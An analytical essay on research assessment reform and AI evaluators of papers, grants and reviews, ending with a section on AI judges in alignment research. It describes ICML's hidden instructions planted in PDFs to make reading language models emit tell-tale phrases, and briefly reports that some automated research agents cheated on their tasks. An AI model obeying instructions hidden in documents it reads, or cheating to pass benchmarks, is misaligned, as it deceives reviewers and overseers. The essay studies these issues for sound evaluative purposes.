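Removing a journal from an index has more immediate consequences. In March 2023 Clarivate, which took over the Web of Science and the impact factor from Thomson Reuters, dropped more than 50 journals from the database. One of them, the International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health, was among the world's largest journals and has published far fewer papers since. Nineteen of the dropped journals belonged to Hindawi, a publisher that had accepted thousands of fraudulent papers. Its owner, Wiley, later retracted more than 11,000 papers and closed the platform, as Rushforth and colleagues recount.

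Removing a bad journal's impact factor works because universities still reward papers in indexed journals. If every university followed DORA and ignored where a paper appeared, losing an impact factor would hardly matter. For now, the best remedy for bad journals relies on the practice DORA is meant to end. It also punishes honest authors, whose papers lose value along with the fraudulent ones.

### The case for keeping the indicators

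Some bibliometricians think the reformers have chosen the wrong target. *The forced battle between peer-review and scientometric research assessment*, a 2024 article by Giovanni Abramo, calls CoARA unsound. Abramo objects to putting peer review first as a general principle because the better method depends on what is being assessed. In 2023, Daniel Torres-Salinas and two colleagues used "bibliometric denialism" to describe the outright rejection of bibliometrics, a field that has spent decades studying the limits of its own measures.

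Daraio, Glänzel and Gorraiz (2025), in *A Responsible Framework for an Appropriate Bibliometric-Based Research Assessment*, agree that people misuse indicators, but argue that much of the criticism concerns the assessment of individual researchers, where bibliometricians had already acknowledged the problems. They think peer review becomes less suitable as the unit being assessed grows from a person to an institution or country. They want evaluators to decide who is being assessed, why and in what context before choosing a measure. They also warn against composite indicators, which combine several measures using arbitrary weights and hide what drives the result. The answer key for SciTaste-Bench has the same weakness.

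Critics rightly say that peer review is itself a flawed standard. Reviewers disagree about which papers to accept and favour famous authors, and the process is expensive. In China, the reform also revived old worries about personal connections. For comparing whole institutions in physics or clinical medicine, well-designed indicators agree fairly closely with review panels and cost far less.

But the critics overstate the conflict. CoARA's text allows quantitative indicators to support expert judgement where they are meaningful and relevant, so the dispute is mainly about which method should be the default. A better framework also wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Bibliometricians warned for years that the impact factor is a poor measure of a single article, and hiring committees used it anyway because it was quick. Busy committees that are expected to consider six dimensions will have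 the same reason to take a shortcut.

Daraio and colleagues also warn that if universities start rewarding a wider range of outputs, researchers may produce those outputs in bulk. Counting uploaded datasets, for example, could fill repositories with data nobody uses. Limiting the number of outputs, as the REF does, might prevent this, though they note that such limits could disadvantage early-career researchers or fields that publish quickly.

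### More peer review, just as AI arrived

CoARA's agreement describes peer review as the most robust method known for assessing quality, with the advantage that it "is in the hands of the research community". OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after the agreement appeared. Reviewers who secretly rely on a chatbot let a company's model do part of the assessment.

The reforms may even have encouraged reviewers to use AI. Looking up an impact factor takes seconds, while reading a candidate's papers takes days. So each metric that an institution abandons in favour of expert judgement creates more work for already overstretched reviewers, who could hand it to a chatbot. Rushforth and colleagues warn that reform could add to the pressure on peer review at a time when its legitimacy is getting harder to defend. There is no direct evidence yet that reviewers at reforming institutions use AI more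 than others do.

However, returning to metrics would not avoid AI. Rushforth and colleagues consider three types of national assessment system and judge that those that count outputs face the greatest threat. If a government pays universities for indexed papers and AI makes papers easy to produce, the count stops measuring anything useful. There are already signs of this. Submissions using data from NHANES, a large US health survey, rose from four a year between 2014 and 2021 to 190 in the first ten months of 2024. Submissions to journals that use the ScholarOne system rose by 33% between 2025 and 2026.

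Panels in large peer review exercises, such as the REF and its Italian equivalent, can at least recognise and mark down poor papers. The danger is that organisers respond to secret AI use with a ban they can't enforce. Rushforth and colleagues also imagine governments asking why they should pay for panels at all if a machine's scores correlate reasonably well with the experts'. A finance ministry might ask this even though the question is premature on the current evidence, since much of the agreement is between averages.

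Advisory systems like the Dutch protocol face the lowest risk. A committee that meets a department's staff can ask about anything odd in the self-evaluation, and neither side gains much by cheating. People can also discuss their use of AI openly when no grant depends on it.

This ranking rests on plausible scenarios rather than measurements, and Rushforth and colleagues work at Leiden University in the Netherlands, whose system ranks best. Their reasoning is still persuasive. Its weakness as advice is that the Dutch system is safe largely because so little money depends on it. If Britain adopted the Dutch approach, it would need another way to divide the money that now depends on the REF, and universities would focus on that instead.

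### Which levers changed behaviour?

Researchers, like the Italian professors, can respond quickly when an assessment starts rewarding something countable. Taking a reward away has proved harder, because most researchers face several rewards at once. China banned one payment but kept a national programme that rewarded the same papers. Many of CoARA's signatories can't finish their reforms until a ministry or funder acts. In both cases, the old incentive remained at higher levels of the system that the reform didn't reach.

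Changes to the application format have a similar limit. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* describes a funder that introduced a two-stage application process, found that applicants' total workload barely fell, and later abandoned the process. Its explanation is that effort depends on the value and number of grants, not on the form of the proposal. The same objection applies to narrative CVs. They change what applicants write about, which may be worthwhile, but not the value of the job or grant at stake.

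The measures with the clearest effects didn't depend on persuading anyone. A lottery changes who receives grants as soon as a funder holds one, and a limit on submissions to an assessment exercise means that extra papers can't count towards it. Delisting a journal ended its impact factor, and suspension seems to have curbed citation trading, at least for a while. But each of these measures is narrow, and none of them stops a committee from ranking candidates by the journals they publish in.

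The slower reforms may yet do better than they appear to. A new promotion rule affects only people who come up for promotion after it, and researchers won't change where they publish until they have seen colleagues succeed under it. CoARA's signatories work to five-year plans, so the first deadlines fall around 2027. Repeating McKiernan's survey at the same universities would be an easy way to find out whether their written rules have changed. Checking whether committees follow those rules would require records of their decisions, which universities rarely release.

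## How should AI evaluators of papers, grants and reviews be overseen?

Most of the rules that bibliometricians wrote for citation metrics also suit AI evaluators, but an AI score is harder for outsiders to check than a citation count. The best-known rules are the ten principles of the Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks and four colleagues published in 2015. Thelwall worked out what each one requires of a language model and added two more. Like declarations against the impact factor, such principles may change little by themselves, so the results of conferences' and funders' attempts to control AI also matter.

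### Expert judgement and false precision

The manifesto's first principle is that numbers should support expert judgement. Thelwall applies this principle to AI, partly because researchers still know little about the models' biases.

King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts, which makes the rule harder to take for granted. Human reviewers also miss a great deal. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, describe an experiment that tested reviewers with eight planted weaknesses. The reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none. Later attempts to train reviewers brought only small, short-lived improvements.

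These results are about finding faults, however. Turner wants an accountable person to decide what to publish. A sensible version of the principle might let AI lead the search for errors but leave the decision to an expert, who would have to give a reason for setting aside any serious error the AI reported.

Hicks and colleagues also wanted evaluators to judge individual researchers by reading their whole body of work. Random errors matter more when there are only a few papers to average, and papers don't show which students a researcher trained. Thelwall sees a limited role for AI when there are many candidates. If 250 people apply for a post, a model could give a second opinion after a quick human sort, or do the first sort for a person to check. But it isn't clear that models can judge a career from a CV.

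Another principle is to avoid false precision. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model tested, gave the same score on all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. This is less alarming than it sounds, because if every paper were equally likely to get an odd score, each run would give the usual score about 94.5% of the time (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). Even so, an evaluator should report the number of runs and the range of scores, and should not reject anyone over a tenth of a point.

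### Fitting the criteria to the mission

AI makes it easier to measure research against an institution's own goals. Citations mostly reflect scientific influence, but a hospital can ask a model to score research for its value to patients, and a government can ask about local usefulness, as in the Mauritian study. Thelwall reports that ChatGPT's scores for the REF's impact case studies, which describe benefits outside universities, correlated moderately strongly with experts' scores.

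Writing such a prompt is much easier than testing whether it works. To test a prompt about scientific impact alone, researchers would need a large set of papers that experts had scored for impact separately from rigour and originality. No such set exists, and Thelwall expects that we won't know for a long time whether AI predicts scientific impact better than citations do. An institution can also choose a poor goal. Some universities treat their league-table position as a core target, and a model could probably score papers for reputation if asked to.

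The manifesto's rule about differences between fields needs little change, since evaluators can rank AI scores within each field as they do citations.

### Checking a score from outside

Transparency is the hardest principle to apply to AI. The citation database OpenAlex publishes the code for all its algorithms, and a researcher who suspects a mistake can count the citations by hand. An organisation that uses AI can publish the model's name and version, the prompt and the method for combining runs. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, outsiders can also run it. But they can't tell from its billions of internal numbers why it gave a paper a score of 2.7.

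Asking the model for its reasons may not help, because language models can write plausible explanations for poor decisions. Human experts are hard to understand too, and Thelwall cites evidence that emotional reactions influence grant reviewers. But AI has the advantage that organisers can experiment on it. They can change an author's university or reword an abstract, run the model a hundred times and see how the score changes. They can't run the same test on a human reviewer, who will remember the first version.

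People also need to be able to check their own results. At a minimum, an author should be able to confirm that the model received the right version of their paper. To reproduce the score, the author also needs the prompt, the model version, the settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The main chat websites don't let users set a seed, although programming interfaces may.

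Even then, an author who gets 2.7 again learns only that the organisation followed its stated procedure. An author who finds a missing citation can have a citation count corrected, but an AI score has no equivalent correction. The right to verify a score therefore does little for authors unless they are also entitled to have a person reconsider it.

### Side effects, updates, cost and copyright

Hicks and colleagues also asked evaluators to consider how an assessment changes behaviour and to review their indicators regularly. Thelwall points out that an AI evaluator's prompt may be the strongest signal to researchers about what to change, so whoever writes it should ask for things worth doing.

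Regular review matters more for AI evaluators than for citation metrics. The impact factor's formula has barely changed in decades, while companies release new AI models several times a year, and each new model or prompt is in effect a new evaluator. Thelwall suggests building collections of expert-scored papers to test each one. Part of any such collection would have to stay secret, since developers could otherwise train models on the experts' scores.

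Thelwall's first addition is to weigh the cost of an assessment against its benefits. A small country that has to pay foreign reviewers might reasonably accept a less accurate method for a minor decision. In the 2021 REF, replacing every panel with AI would have saved only about 5%, because expert review accounted for £24 million of the £471 million cost. Most of the rest presumably went on universities preparing their submissions, and AI could reduce that cost without scoring anything.

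The second addition is to respect copyright, because permission to read a paper doesn't always include permission to process it with AI. British law has an exception for non-commercial research, which may cover an evaluation if the evaluator can argue that it is research. Japan and Singapore extend their exceptions to commercial uses. About 64% of articles published in 2023 were open access, and Thelwall thinks the common Creative Commons licences allow non-commercial scoring by a model that doesn't learn from the text. A university could therefore be allowed to run an analysis that a consultancy is not allowed to run.

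The main concern with unpublished work is confidentiality. Journals that forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts are still exploring AI tools of their own. According to *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (Hoch, 2025), this is because a journal can run its own tool in a secure system and keep the text out of any training data, but can't control which chatbot a reviewer uses.

### Test the system first, or state its assumptions?

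Baumann and colleagues want conferences to meet three requirements before using AI in peer review at scale. Conferences should test the system against attacks, including automated rewriting. They should know how often it reports errors that aren't there, which some current tools do as much as 35% of the time. They should also publish the prompts, the model versions and an account of how the system fits into the review process.

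The first and third requirements conflict, because authors who know the exact prompt can test their papers against it before submitting. A conference could reduce the problem by naming the model and publishing its test results in advance, but showing the prompt only to independent auditors until decisions are made and then releasing it to everyone.

Hullman is more concerned with what a signal means than with whether authors can game it. Even a very accurate tool can lead to bad decisions if nobody has worked out what its output is evidence of. Hullman's example is a check on how often a result survives when analysts make different reasonable choices. If a result held in 80% of the analyses, a reviewer can't conclude that it is 80% likely to be true, because the analyses aren't a random sample and may all share the same flaw.

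Hullman therefore asks designers to specify what the tool detects, what that is supposed to indicate, which decision it should affect and how it might mislead. A calculation based on psychology studies shows why these details matter. Knowing whether a result was statistically significant or had replicated helped to judge whether an effect was large compared with the noise, but not whether it was in the right direction.

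AI-text detection shows why it is useful to distinguish integrity checks from judgements of quality. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* reports that the Pangram detector gave its maximum AI score to 273 of 969 submissions. It cites audits that put the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%, so we would expect about one mistake among 969 human-written papers. If those audits apply to this kind of paper, the detector meets Baumann's requirement for a known error rate. But the maximum score means only that AI-generated text appears throughout the paper. It could justify asking authors how they used AI, but it doesn't show that their arguments are weak.

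The two proposals have complementary weaknesses. Baumann's tests cover only the attacks that someone thought to try, while a designer can follow Hullman's advice perfectly and still state a false assumption. Hullman says in a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, that the method can't establish a tool's usefulness before anyone uses it. Organisers need trials to establish that.

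### Trials at ICLR, NeurIPS and EMNLP

The 2025 ICLR trial, in which an AI agent commented on reviewers' drafts, is the best completed example. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The design was also cautious, since reviewers could ignore the AI's comments, as most did. However, a more informative review doesn't always lead to a better decision, and in later surveys and interviews reviewers raised concerns about fairness and accountability.

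ACL Rolling Review has since piloted a similar tool called REVAS, which flags possible problems in reviews. In *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*, the organisers warn that the tool can flag good reviews and miss poor ones. Such a warning is easy to add and follows Hullman's advice, but busy area chairs may still treat the flags as final judgements.

The 2026 NeurIPS trial gives AI a more direct role in judging papers. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a volunteer reviewer to work alone, with a chatbot, or with a chatbot that offers more structured guidance. They log every exchange, so they can see whether a reviewer asked for help with a proof or for a verdict. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing how each reviewer worked.

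Those ratings may be the weak point, because in an earlier NeurIPS experiment cited by Kim and colleagues, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text. AI could therefore appear to improve reviews just by making them longer. EMNLP avoids this problem by asking authors about the accuracy and relevance of AI reviews, which they see only after replying to the human reviewers. Authors know their papers best, but they are not neutral about criticism. Neither trial had published results by early December 2026.

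### How ICML enforced its ban

In 2026, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, tried to satisfy both supporters and opponents of AI. Its *LLM Policy* had two sets of rules. The conservative rules banned language models from every stage of reviewing. The permissive rules let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to assess the paper or suggest criticisms. For 29% of the main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban.

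To catch violations, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF, which they forbid authors to do. The instructions told any language model that read the PDF to include two particular phrases in its output. The organisers chose the phrases at random from about 170,000, so the chance that even one of 53,000 reviews would contain both of its phrases by coincidence was only about 1 in 10,000. Someone also checked every flagged review by hand.

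*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference caught 398 reviewers, all of them also authors, violating its LLM review policies and rejected the 497 papers they had submitted. Any innocent co-authors lost their papers too, much as honest authors suffer when an index drops their journal.

The method almost never flagged reviewers who had obeyed the ban, but it probably missed most violations. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, while 22.5% of the reviewers who answered an anonymous survey about it admitted using a language model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the hidden phrases could catch only reviewers who uploaded the PDF and copied the output, while the survey counted any use. Under the permissive rules, 36.5% admitted doing something those rules prohibited, often because they were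 overworked or unsure what was allowed.

The organisers also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two sets of rules at random. Acceptance rates were almost identical (27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive rules), as were average scores. Reviews under the permissive rules were 5 to 7% longer.

The trial can't rule out an effect of AI help on scores. Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written when reviewers were randomly assigned to the ban and 35% when they were assigned to the permissive rules, so the choice of rules changed how reviewers wrote in only about 13% of reviews. The average difference in scores was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. Dividing 0.07 by 0.13 gives about 0.5, so AI use could have moved scores in the affected reviews by as much as half a point in either direction without the trial detecting it.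 Kim and colleagues make the general point that they measured the effect of the rules, not of AI use.

Baumann and colleagues call ICML's policy impossible to enforce. That is true for reviewers who carefully hide their AI use, but the threat of losing a paper may still deter careless ones. An official chatbot with a log, as at NeurIPS, might work better than a ban, because reviewers who want help would have less reason to hide it.

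### AI screening at "la Caixa", and the REF

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses AI to screen biomedical grant proposals before peer review. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes three algorithms, trained on past successful applications, that identify proposals unlikely to be funded. In one round, they flagged 122 of 714 proposals. Two human reviewers returned 46 of those to the competition and rejected the other 76. The remaining 638 proposals went to specialist reviewers, and 34 won funding.

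The human check reversed 38% of the AI's recommendations, so it was clearly not a formality. But we don't know how many of the 76 rejected proposals deserved funding. If they were as good as the rest, about four would have won. The true number is probably lower, but the foundation can't find out unless it sends some of them to full review. The two reviewers also presumably knew that the AI had flagged every proposal they saw, which may have made them harsher.

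The foundation could check its existing records to see whether any of the 34 winners were among the 46 reinstated proposals. It should also check whether a system trained on past winners penalises unfamiliar ideas. The "la Caixa" Foundation allows no appeal against dismissal at the eligibility stage of its 2026 health research call. If that stage includes the AI screening, applicants rejected by the screening can't appeal.

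Expert panels will still do the assessing in the next REF. A study funded by Research England recommended that any future use of AI include a human check to confirm that the final judgements rest on academic expertise. Gadd and Parsons, in *Before we automate REF there are three issues we need to talk about*, think this is sensible on the surface but worry that if panel members spend years checking AI assessments instead of reading closely, too few people may be able to do the checking by the 2030s or 2040s. They also point out that half of the study's interviewees came from the Russell Group of research-intensive universities, which make up only about 15% of the institutions in the REF.

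Verification is also weak if the expert sees the AI's score first, because people tend to rely on what a system shows them. Panel members could instead score a random sample of papers before seeing any AI output, which would allow a fair comparison and keep their skills in use.

### A worked example: screening out the weakest 20%

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, sends each to three reviewers and can fund 100. It wants AI to remove the weakest 200 before review, which would save 600 of the 3,000 reviews. Before starting, it could answer Hullman's questions in writing:

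| Question | The funder's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the signal? | The average AI score over ten runs, ranked within each field |
| What should a low rank indicate? | The proposal has almost no chance of funding |
| Which decision does it affect? | Whether the proposal goes to reviewers |
| When might it mislead? | The method is unfamiliar, or the writing is plain |
| How might staff misread it? | They treat the rank as a grade and show it to reviewers |
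| How might applicants respond? | They rewrite proposals with AI until the score rises |

The funder should then run the system on an earlier round and count how many of the winners it would have removed. It should also have another model rewrite some weak proposals and count how many then pass the screen. These tests could rule out a bad system, but applicants in the earlier round weren't writing for an AI evaluator, so the funder also needs a check on live decisions.

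In the blind audit, the funder randomly picks some of the 200 proposals that the AI rejected and sends them to reviewers along with the other 800, without telling the reviewers which are which. Any that score well enough receive funding. A rejection is wrong if the proposal would have won a grant. Since one proposal in ten wins, rejecting 200 by lottery would wrongly reject about 20, or 10% of them, so an AI screen with a 10% wrong-rejection rate is no better than a lottery.

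If the AI has wrongly rejected *W* proposals and the funder audits *n* of the 200, the chance that the audit misses all of them is:

chance of missing all = (200 − *n*)/200 × (199 − *n*)/199 × … (*W* terms)

To have at least a 95% chance of finding one or more, the funder needs an audit of this size:

| Wrong rejections among the 200 | Proposals to audit |
|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 27 |
| 10 (5%) | 51 |
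| 4 (2%) | 105 |
| 2 (1%) | 155 |

These numbers hold only if reviewers always recognise a proposal that deserves funding. If they recognise one only 70% of the time, detecting a 5% rate takes about 75 audits instead of 51. Reviewers will also sometimes praise a weak proposal, so a single apparent mistake isn't enough reason to condemn the system.

The funder therefore needs to set a rule in advance. For example, it could audit 105 proposals and suspend the AI if five or more turn out to be wrong rejections. With accurate reviewers, this rule would never suspend a system that had made only four wrong rejections. It would suspend a system about two times in three if it had made ten, and almost every time if it had made 20.

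The overall error rate can be acceptable even when one field has a serious problem. If the rejected proposals come from five fields with 40 in each, the funder has to audit 21 per field to have a 95% chance of detecting a 10% error rate in any particular field. That is 105 audits in total, compared with 27 to detect the same rate across the whole programme. The funder should also compare applicants by career stage and type of institution, though estimates for small groups will be rough.

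The audit uses up much of the saving. Reviewing 105 proposals takes 315 reviews, so the funder saves 285 reviews, less than 10% of the original workload, instead of 600. If the first round goes well, the funder could audit 51 proposals in the next and save 447 reviews. A small funder with 100 proposals and 20 rejections would have to audit 16 of the 20 to detect a 10% rate, so it might as well review them all.

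Rejected applicants should be told that AI screened their proposal, see which files it read and be able to ask for a human decision without proving a mistake. The person who decides the appeal shouldn't see the AI's score. Appeals can't replace the audit, because confident applicants and those with experienced colleagues are more likely to appeal. Appeals would also further reduce the saving from using AI.

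For every decision, the funder should keep the proposal as submitted, the model's name and version, the prompt, the settings, the random seeds and the score from each run. This is easier with a downloadable model, because a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. If the model or prompt changes, the funder should return to the full audit of 105, because the earlier results apply to a different evaluator.

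Permission to use the AI should expire after a fixed period, perhaps two funding rounds, even if nothing appears to have gone wrong. By then, applicants will have learned more about what the AI rewards, and better models will probably be available. The funder would go back to sending every proposal to reviewers unless new tests justified another term. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the AI instead of on its critics.

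## What do these lessons mean for AI judges in alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. For example, they might train a model to stop flattering its users, or look for signs that it behaves well only during tests.

AI agents can now propose and carry out some alignment research faster than people can read it. In one set of experiments at Anthropic, they produced 1,601 training methods, far more than anyone could check by rerunning them. AI companies therefore want AI to judge the work as well. So far, models choose well when experiments quickly show them whether they are right, but they do much worse when they have to say in advance which research is worth doing.

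### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. It started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have led to those proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was why defences that score well on benchmarks fail against new attacks once a model is in use.

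Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals. Four of them independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

At first the researchers agreed so little that their judgements could hardly serve as an answer key for testing models. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, the other pair of researchers agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgements that the researcher felt strongly confident about. Both the discussions and the restriction to confident judgements were needed to reach that level, as agreement was 59% for confident judgements before discussion and 49% for all judgements after it.

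The recorded discussions suggest why. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the answer key on these pairs 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

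With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The standard error for a model that guesses is:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) = 5.2 percentage points

If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would score 59.6% on average, because the highest of 19 such scores is typically 1.84 standard errors above 50%, and the standard error is 5.2 percentage points. So Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence of any skill, though it is good evidence of a gap between the model and the researchers.

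Part of the gap may be easy to close. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. The researchers and the models were both told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged proposals by that anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

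Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Even the lowest score, about 41%, isn't clearly worse than guessing, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model that got it reliably prefers bad proposals.

One objection is that TASTE may measure first impressions more than considered judgement, because neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and 60 minutes discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models typically produced no more than about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. A careful reviewer would look up earlier work, and 9% of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them didn't know about such work.

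The comparison also favours people in two ways. Only the researchers could talk to each other, and the test used only pairs that at least one researcher had found clear. Nobody selected pairs that a model had found clear. The comparison therefore suggests that models do worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals, on cases that at least one researcher found easy.

The answer key is still a matter of opinion, because nobody carried out the proposals. The ten people whose opinions it records were recruited through two organisations and may share assumptions about which techniques are promising. A model trained to match their judgements could learn those assumptions along with any real insight.

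### Choosing experiments by their results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids that problem by scoring models on what their experiments achieve. Its eight tasks cover topics in AI development such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate AI agent writes the code and runs it, and the model uses the result to design the next one. Each attempt at a task can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

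The 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard for it. The main measure is:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needed to reach it

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about one-thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. It probably chooses experiments more efficiently than the best of two or three experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Fable 5.1 averaged about 1.7, and its interval includes 1, which would mean no advantage.

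Models' speed is improving faster than the quality of their final results. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the expert have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

TASTE and TasteVal differ in more than whether people can check the answer, so comparing them doesn't establish that AI judges do well wherever checking is possible. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the TASTE study, it had many hours instead of a few minutes, and it saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next. Jaffe and Sherburn also set the problems in advance and deliberately chose ones with quick feedback.

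Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, studied a question that should be easier to check than a proposal's importance, namely whether a planned experiment can really test its hypothesis. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, removed the results and used the reviewers' soundness scores as the answer key. Twelve models then judged the plans under two prompts:

| Average for 12 models | Weak plans passed | Sound plans passed | Average accuracy on the two kinds |
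|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

The last column averages the share of weak plans rejected and the share of sound plans passed, so random guessing would score 50%. The strict prompt made the models reject more plans of both kinds, but on average it didn't make them better at telling weak plans from sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, from 62.7% to 69.3%, but GPT-5.4, which scored 69.6% with the standard prompt, rejected every plan with the strict one.

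The average model achieved little as a screen. About 42% of all the plans were weak, and about 37% of the plans it passed under the standard prompt were still weak. The models had a harder task than the ICLR reviewers, who had seen the results. But machine-learning experts also judged 327 of the plans without seeing the results, and the models passed 65% of those the experts considered unsound.

These models were older than the best ones in TasteVal. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) tested newer ones, including Opus 5.5. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small experiments in sets of five, predicted the outcomes and ranked the experiments by value. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

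The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than taking the experiment each model had written down first. The auditors were also AI models, and two of the three were among the models tested, so even this modest result shows only that the models agreed with AI opinions of which experiments were valuable.

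Each of these experiments took at most 45 minutes to run, so slow feedback can't explain why the models ranked them poorly. An experiment can show whether a prediction was right, but not whether the question was worth asking. In one of Kanke's examples, four sets of proposals tested the same idea, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three had predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points and counted as successes, while the fourth had predicted at least 8 and counted as a failure. A lab that rewarded agents for successful predictions would encourage them to set low thresholds.

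*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly didn't choose better questions. Having a result that is easy to check probably explains much of the gap between TASTE and TasteVal, but it also matters that someone else had already chosen the goal.

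### Several ways to measure a fix

If AI is more reliable when a test can settle the question, researchers can give it problems that have good tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), using ten known faults in AI models, such as deception, flattery and bias against social groups. For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, devised training methods and tried them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training per method.

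The way the researchers measured success is useful well beyond these ten faults. Each method received a score on three to five benchmarks:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that gives honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards has closed half the gap, because 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. Suppose a method closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third:

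ordinary mean = (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.4

geometric mean = (0.6 × 0.6 × 0)^(1/3) = 0

The geometric mean requires a method to improve every benchmark, so an agent can't get a respectable score by exploiting the two easiest, as it could with the ordinary mean. The drawback is that a single badly designed benchmark can make a good method fail.

The agents never saw the questions in any benchmark, and they didn't know that one further benchmark existed. On this held-out test, the top-scoring method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over, which is good evidence that using several benchmarks matters.

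The last check was a separate audit with a tool called Petri. One AI model invents new situations and talks to the trained model for up to five turns, and an AI judge scores the trained model's worst behaviour. The new methods reduced the faults in almost every comparison and also worked on larger models. A few of the agents' attempts involved cheating, but none of the reported methods came from those attempts.

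The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but this check was weak because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check allowed this. Any one of these drops could be chance, but drops in all ten runs suggest that the methods do make the model worse at following instructions.

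### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

For each fault, the winning method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases its score upward, because a method can win partly through luck.

Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each truly closes 30% of the gap, but random error moves the measured scores up or down by about 4 points (one standard deviation). The highest of 150 random draws is typically about 2.65 standard deviations above the average, so:

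expected best score = 30 + 2.65 × 4 = 40.6

The winner appears to beat the others by more than 10 points, although they are all the same.

Real methods also differ in true quality. If that quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the best score is about 30 + 2.65 × 5 = 43.3. Differences in true quality account for only 9/25 of the variance in scores, so the winner's true quality is about 30 + 13.3 × 9/25 = 34.8. The chosen method is better than average, but its score exaggerates the improvement almost threefold.

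Retesting the winner on new data removes this error. It would do the same for authors who keep the best of many AI-scored drafts. Chen and colleagues used the held-out test to choose among the leading methods, then audited the chosen one with Petri. They didn't use Petri scores to select anything, so luck in the earlier rounds can't have inflated the audit's result.

Their comparison with people is less secure. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten faults, and the AI agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But for each fault, this compares the best of about 150 AI attempts with the best of about four human ideas. Assuming the same 4-point error and three training runs for each human idea, luck alone would give the AI a lead of roughly 8 points even if all the methods were equally good. The researchers also couldn't revise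 their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and conclude only that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

### Counterparts in research assessment

Most of these safeguards have a counterpart in the reform of citation metrics or in the design of assessment exercises.

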